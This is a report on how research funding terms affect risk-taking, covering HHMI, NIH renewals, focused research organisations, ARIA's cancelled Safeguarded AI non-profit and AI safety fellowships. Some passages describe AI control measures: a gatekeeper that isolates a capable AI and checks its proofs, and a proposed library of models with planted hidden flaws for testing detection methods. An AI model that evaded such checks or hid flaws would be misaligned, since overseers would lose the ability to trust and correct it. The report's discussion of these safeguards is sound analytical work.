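As grants got larger, professors were more likely to say they would expand ongoing projects and somewhat less likely to say they would start in new directions. The second effect is uncertain after accounting for the number of comparisons, but it still matters to programmes that hope larger grants will lead to more exploration, because it runs against that common assumption. Neither the length nor the size of a grant made professors more likely to say they would improve the accuracy of their work.

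In a second exercise, Myers and Tham offered each professor a short grant and a longer one, and asked how much money the longer one would have to provide for the two to seem equally good. On average, professors would give up about $57,000 of a $780,000 grant for one more year. They valued a 1% increase in money more than three times as highly as a 1% increase in time. But the professors who cared most about money relative to time included those who could most easily find funding elsewhere, so someone whose field has few funders should value an extra year more.

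Funders have rarely made small grants that last a long time, though these would suit a theorist. Of the 222,041 grants that Myers and Tham examined at large US universities between 2000 and 2012, fewer than 1.5% lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million.

The evidence on tolerance comes mainly from companies. *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (Tian and Wang, 2010) found that start-ups with more failure-tolerant venture investors were later more innovative. *Innovation and Incentives* (Lerner and Wulf, 2007) found that companies whose research heads had more of their pay deferred produced more heavily cited patents, while short-term bonuses made no difference. Both results fit Manso's model, but neither shows what would happen if a funder became more tolerant, because investors and start-ups choose each other. Studies of funded start-ups also leave out those that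 tolerant investors turned down, the group Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expect tolerance to hurt.

Tenure is the most forgiving arrangement in academic life, but its results look worse than HHMI's. In Tripodi and colleagues' study, the share of highly cited papers fell after tenure. Among HHMI investigators it rose, because their top papers increased faster than their total output. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different methods and professors receiving tenure are at a particular stage of their careers. One plausible reason for the gap is that tenure removes the threat of dismissal but provides little else, much like the fixed wage in the lemonade game. HHMI adds research money, demanding feedback, and a second review that more than a quarter of investigators fail.

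### What renewal panels punish

If tolerance helps, it matters how intolerant ordinary funders are. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 periods of R01 funding held by 37,222 investigators between 1980 and 2015. About 45% were renewed. Because they had no access to rejected proposals, they judged each project's risk by applying four measures to the papers it produced.

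| Sign of risk in the papers | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth against safest tenth |
|---|---|
| Large gap between the most and least cited paper | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Later research cites the paper but ignores the work it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics that nobody else funded through the same panel had proposed | 4.0 points lower |

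Novel projects, which combined topics in ways new to biomedicine as a whole, were more likely to win renewal, by about as much as risky projects were less likely. So a panel can prefer new ideas and still turn away people who change direction or work alone. Investigators who changed direction had a lower renewal rate even when their original proposal had announced the change and NIH had approved it.

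Azoulay and Greenblatt don't claim that risk caused the refusals. They controlled for each investigator's age, citations, past funding and institution, and in some versions for the number and quality of the papers. In some cases, controlling for the papers narrowed the gap but didn't close it. An investigator may also have changed topic because the original project was going badly, in which case the panel was right to hesitate. They also count investigators who never applied for renewal the same as those who applied and lost. But the sample leaves out risky proposals that never got a first grant and projects that produced no papers, so the real penalty may be larger.

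They also tried to work out whether the penalty was too high. If panels held risky and safe projects to the same standard, the risky projects they funded should do no better afterwards. But patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often on all four measures, although one of the four reversed after controlling for earlier output. Most of the measures also showed a heavier penalty for people on their first R01 or early in their careers, and a lighter one for members of the National Academies. Some of these differences are imprecise, but the pattern is the reverse of what a funder should want, because a newcomer's record is weak evidence of what she could do, and the funder would learn a lot from one good result.

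Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of people who had received money from Fast Grants, an emergency programme with quick decisions, in which 78% said they would change their research a great deal if they didn't have to satisfy their funders. That supports Ricón's objection to models that treat the list of possible projects as fixed. Researchers write the proposals they think a funder will accept, so stricter or looser terms change what gets proposed as well as what gets funded. Myers and Tham reach a related conclusion, that grant terms affect who applies more than what recipients do with the money.

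### What carries over to alignment

The timing is the easiest part to apply to alignment research. HHMI investigators took four or five years to pull ahead, even though they already had working labs and years of results. A funder who gives alignment researchers a three-year fellowship and counts their papers at the end should expect to see no gain, whether or not the fellowship is working.

These measures of success are harder to apply to AI safety. Being among the most cited 1% of papers is a useful measure in the life sciences because there are so many papers. In a field that produces a few hundred relevant papers a year, the top 1% would be a handful, and most would probably be about whichever models were popular that year. The expert ratings in the Pioneer evaluation are a better starting point, but HHMI can fill its review panels with distinguished scientists from outside its programme,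 whereas in alignment theory the few people able to judge a piece of work may have written it, supervised it or argued against it.

Small sample size is another problem. Based on 69 investigators, the best estimate was that HHMI support nearly doubled their number of top papers, but the margin of error was wide. A similar study of 20 alignment fellows, with a proportionally smaller comparison group, would have a margin of error almost twice as wide. Even if the true effect were as large, the result would be statistically significant only about one time in three.

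The effect of long funding also depends on who gets it. HHMI chose people who already had an independent record, and Myers and Tham found that extra time encouraged risk only among professors with permanent posts. Many alignment researchers have neither an independent record nor a permanent post. For them, the evidence for a longer grant on its own is thin, and the evidence for a longer grant that comes with a job is better. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), whom Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, estimated that winning an NIH grant led to only about one extra paper in five years, in part because people who missed out found money elsewhere. Alignment has only a handful of funders, so rejected applicants are less likely to find other money, and winning or missing a grant probably makes more difference.

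A few of HHMI's terms would be cheap to copy. If a funder paid in full for two years of support after a failed review, and 15.5% of its fellows needed it, the cost would be 0.31 years of support per fellow, or about 6% on top of a five-year award. Every fellow would then know that failing the first review didn't mean looking for a job the next month. Asking for a few chosen pieces of work instead of a full list costs nothing, and in alignment those pieces could include a refuted proposal with its counterexample. NIH panels were less likely to renew people who changed direction, even with permission, so a funder who wants fellows to drop bad ideas should write into the renewal criteria that doing so counts in their favour.

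Alignment funders could also produce better evidence than biology has. Ricón urges funders to randomise some of their decisions, and grant length is easier to randomise than selection. A funder with 40 fellowships could choose the fellows as usual, then draw lots for which 20 get two years and which 20 get four. After eighteen months, it could ask the fellows whether they were working on a problem they would have thought too risky to start on a one-year grant, and have someone who doesn't know which group each fellow is in check the answers against their notes. With groups that small, twelve fellows in the four-year group against four in the two-year group would be good evidence that the extra time mattered, but seven against four would not.

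## How does a focused research organisation work?

A focused research organisation (FRO) pays a whole team for several years to work on one problem, which the founders and funders choose before most of the staff arrive. HHMI also gives researchers time, but it supports individual biologists and lets them choose their own problems.

According to MIT, the idea of the focused research organisation (FRO) came out of conversations among researchers who were mostly working on brain mapping in Ed Boyden's laboratory there. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, two early advocates, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), asked the next US administration to set up 16 FROs for about $1 billion. Philanthropists acted before the government did, and in 2021 Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that helps teams start FROs.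 By April 2026 it had launched ten in the United States, according to its press release (Convergent Research, 2026).

The founders looked for projects that needed 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20–50 million and three to seven years, as Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) explain in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*. A team of 20 with $35 million over five years has $350,000 per person per year to cover salaries, equipment and rent.

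A focused research organisation (FRO) should take on a problem that neither universities nor companies have a reason to solve. One FRO, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, aims to make measuring the proteins in single cells 100 times cheaper. Projects like this can be hard to fit into a university lab because they involve a lot of engineering that no journal would publish, and engineers who expect industry wages. A company could hire the engineers, but its investors would want a product to sell, whereas an FRO is supposed to make its results widely available.

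### From an idea to an ending

Convergent starts by asking scientists what missing tool or dataset is holding back their field. Researchers seldom develop such ideas unprompted, because they are busy with experiments and have no reason to plan a thirty-person project without an offer of funding. Convergent therefore holds workshops, hires fellows to study particular fields and invites proposals from anyone. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 missing capabilities across the sciences would suit an FRO. Funding them all at the usual budget would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion. Convergent Research's *Get involved* reports almost $400 million secured since 2021, from more than 30 funders.

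A team with an idea sends in a few pages, which Convergent discusses with experts. Convergent doesn't fund FROs itself, so it then looks for an interested donor. Once it finds one, it helps the founders write a full technical proposal, with milestones and a plan for passing on the results, for outside experts to review. A good idea that appeals to no donor in the network goes no further. Sam Rodriques called this process "somewhat ad hoc" in *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. He hopes government agencies will hold open calls instead. The US National Science Foundation has announced a pilot programme of up to $1 billion for independent research organisations.

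Recruiting went better than the founders had feared. They had been unsure whether good scientists would give up academic freedom, and the prospect of tenure or company shares, for a temporary job in an untested kind of organisation. Marblestone and colleagues report that senior academics, including department chairs, have joined, although FROs still struggle to compete with large technology companies for some highly paid posts. That difficulty matters for alignment, where the main rival employers are AI companies. Managing people proved harder than recruiting them, and Convergent now recommends executive coaches for FRO leaders and early hires with industry experience.

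The original plan was to give an FRO five years of money at the start. Its runway, the time it can operate on the money it already has, would then last its whole planned life. But some FROs have to raise more midway, which the founders found especially difficult for a fast-moving team. Suppose the 20-person FRO above starts with $14 million and spends $7 million a year. It runs out after two years, so if finding a new donor takes nine months, its leaders must have something impressive to show by month fifteen. They would then have the same problem as Ruth, and twenty people's salaries would depend on solving it.

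Convergent now urges teams to cut their budgets to what they really need and to secure as much of that money as possible before launch. It also wants ways to start some projects with just enough money to test whether a full-sized FRO is practical. These aims conflict because full funding protects the staff, while a small first payment lets the funder stop, an option that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think makes bold projects affordable.

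Milestones needed the most rethinking. Many early proposals copied DARPA, the US defence research agency, which writes numerical targets into its contracts for the end of a project and for points along the way. Such targets worked badly because teams couldn't predict years ahead what they would need to achieve by a given date, and because they learned most from failures. Convergent Research now advises a fixed overall aim, which it calls a North Star, with nearer goals that the team revises several times a year. Its *About Focused Research Organizations* still describes the model as one of "prespecified, quantifiable technical milestones" and goals that do not change, though the strategy may.

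Go/no-go points, which test the premise of the project, matter more under the new approach because a team that keeps revising its own targets can always appear to be on schedule. Convergent has seats on FRO boards and acts as a go-between with funders, who may have different priorities. It can hold a team to its most important milestones, argue for a change of direction or help replace the leadership.

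The founders don't report how often a go/no-go point has ended an FRO. In April 2026, Convergent Research's *Ecosystem* listed ten FROs and marked none as closed. If each had a one-in-five chance of failing its main test, the chance of all ten surviving would be about 11%. Some are too young to have faced such a test, and others may have changed course instead of closing. Convergent also stops some projects before launch. A donor can pay $1 million or more for prospective founders to investigate the riskiest parts of a plan full-time, which costs far less than finding a flaw in an FRO's third year.

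FRO teams plan from the start for how the organisation will end. Rodriques and Marblestone proposed that FROs should not ordinarily be renewed, so that they wouldn't drift from their purpose or become ageing institutions. A finished tool might pass to a permanent foundation, a government body, a company or a larger research project. Each FRO also has a committee of experts to help it find people who will use its work, because the founders learned that people don't automatically adopt a working prototype.

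### The clock that everyone shares

An engineer who joins a fully funded FRO at the start has no grant to renew, and her salary doesn't depend on a paper in month seven. Her managers still check her work against quarterly objectives, and Marblestone and colleagues give "rerun sample set 57" as an example. But a failed experiment can lead to a new objective the next quarter, whereas it would have left a gap in Ruth's application to renew her grant.

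The FRO's leaders have less protection, since they answer to the board and may have to find more money. Rodriques wants FROs to publish "early and often" and to talk to funders even when they don't need money, because both bring useful criticism. He strongly disagrees with founders who think their funding lets them ignore publishing and fundraising. FROs mostly release preprints, since journals are too slow for a five-year project.

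In exchange for this protection, staff accept a shared deadline, the end of the organisation. Someone who joins a five-year FRO after eighteen months has three and a half years left. If she starts looking for work nine months before the end, she can give the work her full attention for less than three years. Her colleagues will be looking at the same time, and those with the best prospects may leave first, when the FRO still needs people to hand over what it has built.

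Rodriques and Marblestone's proposal included support for departing staff. Convergent tells people who hesitate to join a temporary organisation that, if the FRO goes well, they will probably be the world's experts in a field it created. That is little comfort to someone whose FRO discovers that its premise was wrong, because she might have few papers and no new field to work in. Two years of tapering support, which HHMI gives after a failed review, would help her more than it would help her successful colleagues.

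### The Lean FRO

The Lean FRO is the best-known FRO and has the fullest public record. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. In July 2023 the Lean FRO announced a five-year mission to make Lean easier to use, able to handle larger projects and eventually self-sustaining (Lean FRO, 2023). Its first funders were the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the philanthropist Richard Merkin. Slides by its staff, hosted by the Icelandic research centre ICE-TCS, list 22 people and new funding from the financier Alex Gerko in July 2025, two years into its mission.

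The Lean FRO publishes its plans, which makes it possible to see what happened to some of its promises.

| Item | Plan for August 2024 to July 2025 | Plan for August 2025 to July 2026 | Plan for September 2026 to February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code generator | To do if time allowed | In use since June 2025, with improvements planned | Design of further improvements, with coding to start in 2027 |
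| Library for running web servers | Promised | Promised again | No separate item |
| Tool that formats code automatically | No item | Promised | Promised again |
| Standard library | A document on its scope | A release candidate for version 1.0 | Basic parts to move close to a stable version |
| Software for writing mathematical documents | A new version | Output as PDFs and interactive websites | Both working, with wider use as the next aim |

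The Lean FRO delivered some large items and moved others into its next plan. Under a contract that pays by milestone, as the Alignment Project's does, the late items could have delayed payment. In September 2026 the Lean FRO also replaced its yearly plans with six-monthly ones because the field was changing too quickly. It declined to build a debugger that users had often requested, reasoning that AI agents were already good at finding and fixing bugs and that the work would matter less every month. The decision is a small example of what go/no-go points are for, since the team gave up a popular goal and published its reasons.

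It is harder to say how much of Lean's success is due to the FRO. Marblestone and colleagues credit the organisation with helping Google DeepMind's AI programs reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and enabling a system from the company Harmonic to reach gold-medal standard in 2025. But Lean is older than the FRO. By June 2024, when the FRO was less than a year old, more than 300 mathematicians had contributed to Mathlib, a community library of 1.56 million lines of mathematics in Lean. Companies and volunteers would have kept using and improving the language without the FRO, perhaps more slowly.

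The Lean FRO's five years end in mid-2028, but Lean's users will still need someone to fix faults and release new versions. In its 2024 plan, the organisation hoped to become a foundation like those that look after Linux and the programming language Rust. The plan that runs to February 2027 covers only technical work, with no item on the foundation. If the staff don't know who will employ them after 2028, some may start looking for other jobs well before then.

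### Two organisations near their ending

An FRO can lead to a company within a few years, as happened with Forest Neurotech, which develops ultrasound devices that read and influence brain activity. It launched as an FRO in 2023 with money from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and other donors. In January 2026 two of its co-founders, Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, appeared among the founders of Merge Labs, which had $252 million in initial funding, about five times the largest usual FRO budget. *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* (Core Memory) traces Merge Labs partly to an introduction between Norman and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in September 2024. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Merge Labs began as an internal project at Forest.

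The founders of the FRO model could fairly call this a success, because they want companies to take up FRO technology where that is the best way to spread it. It also means two leaders of a non-profit took on a much larger commercial project within three years of the non-profit's launch. Convergent promises that academics and non-profits will keep free use of FRO inventions for research, whatever the commercial plan. How well Forest keeps that promise will be a better test of the model than the size of the investment.

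Cultivarium, one of the earliest FROs, makes tools for growing and engineering microbes that most laboratories can't use. Near the end of its planned life, it won a place on a British scheme that develops contractors for the research programmes of ARIA, a government agency, the local newsletter Watertown Bio reported in late 2025. It will stay in Massachusetts. Contract work could keep the team together, but it would also bring back the clients and renewals that the FRO had removed.

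### Who checks the results

Nearly all the evidence on FROs comes from people who run or fund them, and even their numerical claims can change as they repeat them. Marblestone and colleagues write that Parallel Squared can process nearly 30 times as many protein samples in parallel. In the FAS interview, Marblestone described the gain as a 27-fold improvement in cost-performance. Running 27 samples at once cuts the cost per sample 27-fold only if machine time is the whole cost. If machine time were 80% of the cost, the saving would be a little over fourfold.

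No outside study of FRO results seems to have appeared yet. The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) announced a project on the launch of the first British group, which came out of a residency that Convergent ran with ARIA. The researchers will use interviews and documents and partner with Convergent's UK arm. This may teach them a good deal about how FROs start, but they won't be able to tell whether the same money would have achieved more in universities. Rodriques himself says the model is "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

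### The problem has to come first

Convergent says it often has to turn away proposals to hire 20 excellent researchers for separate, open-ended projects in the same building, or to work directly on the biggest intellectual challenge in a field. Much of alignment theory resembles one or the other. Marblestone tells applicants to say what they will build and who will use it, rather than propose investigating a question.

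Ruth's checking problem would fail that test. Suppose a colleague of hers wants to build a public library of 1,000 AI models, each with a known hidden flaw, so that researchers can compare methods for finding flaws.

| Test | Ruth's checking problem | The library of flawed models |
|---|---|---|
| Can the founders say what will exist at the end? | No, because she doesn't know what a solution would look like | Yes, 1,000 models with documented flaws |
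| Could an outsider tell when it was half finished? | No | Yes, by counting and testing the models |
| Does it need a large team working on one system? | No, a few theorists could do it | Yes, engineers would have to train, test and maintain the models |
| Would a university or company do it anyway? | A university might | Probably not, since there is little to publish and nothing to sell |

If the planted flaws don't resemble those that would appear in a dangerous system, the FRO will have spent five years and perhaps $35 million on a proxy problem. Since counting finished models wouldn't reveal this mistake, a go/no-go point could guard against it only by testing the premise, for example by checking after a year whether methods that find planted flaws also find flaws that nobody planted.

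Judging by the founders' experience with milestones, an FRO can change its plan many times, so theorists have a little more room than it appears from the table. But an FRO still has to know its goal before it hires twenty people. At most, Ruth could use the stage before that, in which a donor would pay for her and a colleague to spend a year finding out whether any part of the checking problem can be turned into something a team could build.

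## Has alignment research been done in a focused research organisation?

The nearest attempt came from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spent more than a year preparing to fund a new non-profit for AI safety and then decided against it. The non-profit would have been part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed and directed by David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. Its premise was that the most capable AI systems might be too dangerous to use directly, so it looked for a safe way to benefit from them rather than a way to give them the right aims. This is close to the Alignment Project's aim of blocking dangerous actions even when AI systems attempt them.

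### What the organisation would have built

Safeguarded AI would have put what ARIA called a gatekeeper between a powerful AI system and the world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from that April, describes the parts. For a power grid, for example, engineers would use AI assistants to help write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety rule, such as keeping the chance of a blackout in the next hour below one in a million. A much more capable AI system, which security measures would cut off from the real grid, would design a controller and prove that it obeys the rule in the model. A separate program would check the proof, which is far easier than finding it. If a safety check failed once the controller was in use, a backup controller would take over.

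The engineers have to trust their own model and rule, but not the AI system that designed the controller. A proof about a bad model of the grid is little evidence about the real grid.

The non-profit would have done the machine learning, training AI systems to turn expert knowledge into mathematical models, draw reliable conclusions from those models, prove that a plan was safe, and produce the controllers. Other teams in the programme would write the mathematical language, the software and the applications. ARIA wanted to disprove the claim that AI with such guarantees could never compete commercially with AI without them.

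### A competition in two phases

In August 2024, ARIA (2024) invited short expressions of interest from possible founders. Its revised programme thesis of the same month, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), already included a plan for a single award for all the machine-learning work.

The April 2025 call opened Phase 1, which offered up to five teams a total of £1 million. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two people for three and a half months, solely to produce a full application for Phase 2. ARIA funded a handful of teams. They could meet davidad and Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director, at least twice for about 90 minutes. They could also charge ARIA for lawyers and accountants, which it doesn't normally allow, because some teams would have to create a legal entity.

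ARIA's Phase 2 call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened in June and closed on 1 October. Anyone could apply, whether or not they had won Phase 1 money. The winner would receive £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants could write up to ten pages about the technology and up to 40 about the organisation.

ARIA set strict requirements for the organisation because the technology could do harm in the wrong hands. It had to be a British non-profit with excellent cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but they could create a separate non-profit with its own board. Applicants had to explain how they would choose and replace board members, how they would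 make the non-profit structure as hard as possible to undo, and how they would stop the technology from leaving through a spin-off or an exclusive licence. They also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

ARIA said it didn't know what the best governance would look like. It reserved the right to share one team's governance ideas with the others, and it let teams publish their own.

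The planned organisation resembled an FRO but differed in several ways.

| | Usual FRO | ARIA's planned organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $20–50 million | £18 million, plus at least £3.6 million from others |
| Length | Three to seven years | Two years under the award |
| Goal | A tool or dataset the founders can describe | Four linked objectives, with the methods still unknown |
| Results | Widely available | Secure by default, with a review before any release |
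| Ending | Closes or hands over its work | Finds other money and continues |

Two years is very little time to found an institution and do research in it. If hiring took six months and the leaders started raising new money nine months before the end, they would have nine months for undivided research. ARIA asked for little reporting, with technical milestones and a light quarterly update, and encouraged applicants to list many research directions, expecting them to drop most. These terms suit exploration, but they would have lasted less time than many ordinary grants.

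Secrecy would have made the pressure of job-search deadlines worse. ARIA expected the team to work in a secure environment and to guard its algorithmic ideas as well as its models. Someone who worked there in 2026 and 2027 could have left with excellent work that she was not free to show a hiring committee, whereas FRO staff at least have preprints to show.

### Why ARIA stopped

ARIA never made the award. Davidad explained why in an interview published on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous twelve months, every new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had exceeded his expectations, as had measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities. He now thought that ordinary progress would soon supply many of the abilities the organisation was meant to develop, and that he would probably choose no winner.

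He mentioned this to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping the competition at once. "Honestly, it didn't occur to me," davidad said of abandoning the process so close to the deadline. He agreed quickly, as did ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur.

A change in forecast can reverse such a decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose working components would be worth £80 million to the public and the organisation had an even chance of producing them. If nobody else would produce them, the £18 million award buys an expected £40 million of benefit. If there is a 60% chance that AI companies' general models will soon do the same job, the expected benefit falls to £16 million, which is less than the award. The award breaks even when that chance is 55%.

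The evidence behind the new forecast was stronger for some of the organisation's objectives than for others. The METR measurements in the interview concern software work. Finding proofs is a similar task, since an automatic checker can immediately verify whether a proof is correct. A model of a power grid is harder to score, and a wrong one may look right for years, so progress in software is weaker evidence that general AI models will be good at building trustworthy grid models.

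By May 2026 Ammann had become the programme's director, and the new programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, cites another reason, the fading prospect of a timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. ARIA had hoped that the non-profit would help build such cooperation. When ARIA changed the programme's applications work as well, it gave a related reason on the programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, which was that AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. A secure non-profit is less useful as a safe route to powerful AI if anyone can already buy access to something similar.

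### Where the money went

ARIA moved the £18 million into the part of the programme that builds open-source tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs about software and machines. It now expects large numbers of AI agents to be the tools' heaviest users. Davidad argued that better AI models make such tools more useful, and that AI companies may use the tools to train better models, because incorrect work is less likely to pass a proof checker than a set of software tests.

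People who already had contracts lost little. ARIA said that the teams building the tools would keep their contracts, funding and objectives. ARIA's August 2026 list, *Safeguarded AI*, includes 22 theory projects, of which 15 were active and seven closed. The closed projects include Vanessa Kosoy's work on a mathematical theory of AI safety, but the list doesn't show which projects finished on schedule and which stopped early. Teams exploring applications in areas such as energy and medicine supply could complete their current projects, but ARIA cancelled the larger competition planned to follow.

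The change left the plan without a maintainer for the programme's software. The non-profit was supposed to take over maintenance in autumn 2027, a few months before the programme ends, and Ammann lists who will look after the tools among the problems she had not yet solved. The Lean FRO, whose proof-checking language is the same general kind of tool, faces a similar problem in 2028.

The applications money now goes to cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The competition offered £2.5–3.5 million to each team building secure systems and £2–3 million to a team attacking them, according to *ARIA*, a notice from the government-backed innovation network Innovate UK Business Connect. A further call, listed on the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, opened in September 2026. Teams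 are to work in eight-week sprints, and outside attackers will test each finished system.

Some of this work still bears on AI safety, since one aim is to contain AI agents. But the programme has moved from making powerful AI systems safe to use towards protecting society from attacks that AI makes easier. It also relies more on AI systems themselves. Ammann assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without anyone trusting them blindly, because a checker will catch a false proof. But a checker can't detect whether the agents and their human colleagues have proved the right thing, so people still have to read the specifications carefully. She says the programme will keep monitoring whether alignment methods still work as models improve.

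### Good funding or a failed plan?

ARIA stopped at about the best time for its own budget. It had committed at most £1 million to Phase 1, about a twentieth of the cost of both phases. If it had reached the same conclusion nine months into 2026, it would have spent nearly £7 million, assuming even spending. A new team, some of whom might have moved to Britain for the job, would also have been looking for work. The power to stop after a cheap first stage, which Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call a guillotine, worked here much as they say it should.

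Phase 1, however, was designed to show which team could run the organisation. ARIA ended the competition because of outside news about whether anyone needed the organisation at all. It had warned in April that it might fund no one, but only if it lacked confidence in the applicants. It had set no date for reviewing whether the organisation was still needed, and the decision came out of a conversation that might not have happened.

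ARIA could have built a proper go/no-go point into the application form. It asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed on each objective, and to predict how those scores would change over two years from their own work and from general AI progress. It could have promised in advance to cancel the award if general AI progress was likely to account for most of the change. Applicants would then have known about the risk before they wrote 50 pages and asked donors and future colleagues for conditional promises. ARIA's accounts don't include the time applicants lost. Ten unpaid teams of two, working for three months each, would have spent five person-years of skilled labour.

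Whether this counts as a long plan failing depends on what ARIA promised. *Term-limited by design* (ARIA, 2026) describes programme directors who usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension. The deadline is meant to push them to cut what isn't working. ARIA says directors actively manage its researchers and sometimes redirect them, unlike people who work independently over long periods. Davidad handed over to Ammann after almost three years. Gur (2026), in *Stay bold, ARIA*, credits the agency's choices to "hunger for impact rather than fear of failure", and ending a competition in public fits that description. So ARIA tolerates failure in that it admits mistakes quickly and doesn't seem to punish its own staff for them, but it doesn't offer a researcher like Ruth five years of undisturbed work.

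On balance, this was a sound decision about a project whose premise had weakened. It is little evidence of whether an FRO can do alignment research, because nobody ever worked in this one. Most of the application dealt with how to govern a secure, independent body that holds powerful AI in the public interest, and better models don't answer that question. ARIA could reply that such a body needs something of its own to guard, but the decision still ended the governance experiment along with the machine learning work.

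The episode suggests adding a fifth test to the four that separated Ruth's checking problem from the library of flawed models. Anyone proposing an FRO in this field would also consider what happens to its goal if AI improves faster than the founders expect.

| Goal | Effect of faster AI progress |
|---|---|
| ARIA's machine-learning components | Lose value, because general models can do the same work |
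| ARIA's tools for writing and checking proofs | Gain users, although AI agents may also build rival tools |
| A secure non-profit with a public-interest board | Still needed if powerful AI remains in few hands |
| A library of 1,000 models with known flaws | Becomes cheaper to build, but old models may teach less about new ones |

A biology instrument passes this test more easily because AI companies are unlikely to produce one as a side effect of training a better model.

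### Two British organisations, neither in AI safety

One part of ARIA was giving up on a new AI organisation while another part was paying to create FROs. The agency had asked Convergent Research to run a residency in Britain, in which would-be founders develop an idea and learn how to run an FRO. The non-profit aimed to launch at least one organisation, according to its *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025), and planned to work with ARIA's programme directors to find problems in their fields that a shared tool or dataset could solve.

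The residency produced two focused research organisations, which Convergent Research announced in April 2026. Meridial has an initial £14 million from ARIA to build a microscope system that tracks connections between brain cells in living animals, and Echo Labs has an initial £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. Neither organisation's published description includes an AI safety aim. Their combined £21 million is more than the award ARIA cancelled, so ARIA's change of mind about Safeguarded AI was not a judgement against setting up new research organisations.

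Both projects fit the usual FRO pattern better than davidad's did. Their founders can say what they intend to build, other scientists can use it, and a partly working version would still be useful. Their funding is an "initial award", though, so the teams may have to raise more before they finish, as some American FROs did.

The residency's design also made a safety FRO depend on what ARIA's directors wanted at the time. Convergent was looking for gaps in the directors' fields, and the directors of Safeguarded AI had just decided that the machine-learning gap would close by itself. They filled the other gaps with grants to existing teams.

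## What have multi-year fellowships done for AI safety researchers?

A focused research organisation has to know its goal before it hires anyone, so it can't take on Ruth's checking problem. A fellowship can start with a less definite goal, because the funder chooses a person, who can usually revise her plans as she learns. In AI safety, such awards have paid for doctorates, professors' projects and two years of deciding what to work on. One non-profit has also employed a researcher to pursue the same question for several years.

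| Award | What it pays for | Term | People appointed | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship | A doctorate in AI existential safety | Five years, extension possible | 15 listed | Paused |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | A doctorate on any AI topic | Up to five years, renewal possible | About 40 | No class found after 2022 |
| AI2050 | A project by an academic or research leader | Three years, formerly two | 127 | Running |
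| Research Scholars Programme | A salary while choosing a direction | Two years | 19 in the first two cohorts | Host institute closed |
| Steven Byrnes at the Astera Institute | One researcher's long-running question | No public end date | One | In post in late 2025 |

### Paying for a doctorate

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, offers the most explicit protection for doctoral work on AI safety. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, a Buterin fellow gets tuition and fees for five years, $40,000 a year to live on in the US, UK or Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. The work must concern AI existential safety, meaning the ways AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and how to prevent them. FLI's definition includes mathematical theories of advanced AI systems, so work as abstract as Ruth's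 could qualify.

FLI lists eight fellows in its class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. It is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, and it has given no date for reopening.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a similar fellowship with fewer restrictions, giving fellows "a broad mandate" to decide which research would do the most good (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, 2019). One 2019 fellow, Aidan Gomez, was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, which would make AI more capable but not necessarily safer.

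Competition for the Open Phil AI Fellowship was intense. Good Ventures published the figures for the first class in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018), and Open Philanthropy published those for three later classes in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020), *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022).

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Estimated cost |
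|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1.14 million |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2.33 million |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2.30 million |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | $1.00 million |
| 2022 | Not published | 11 | $1.84 million |

Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) lists five fellows and $1.3 million, perhaps because one person later dropped out.

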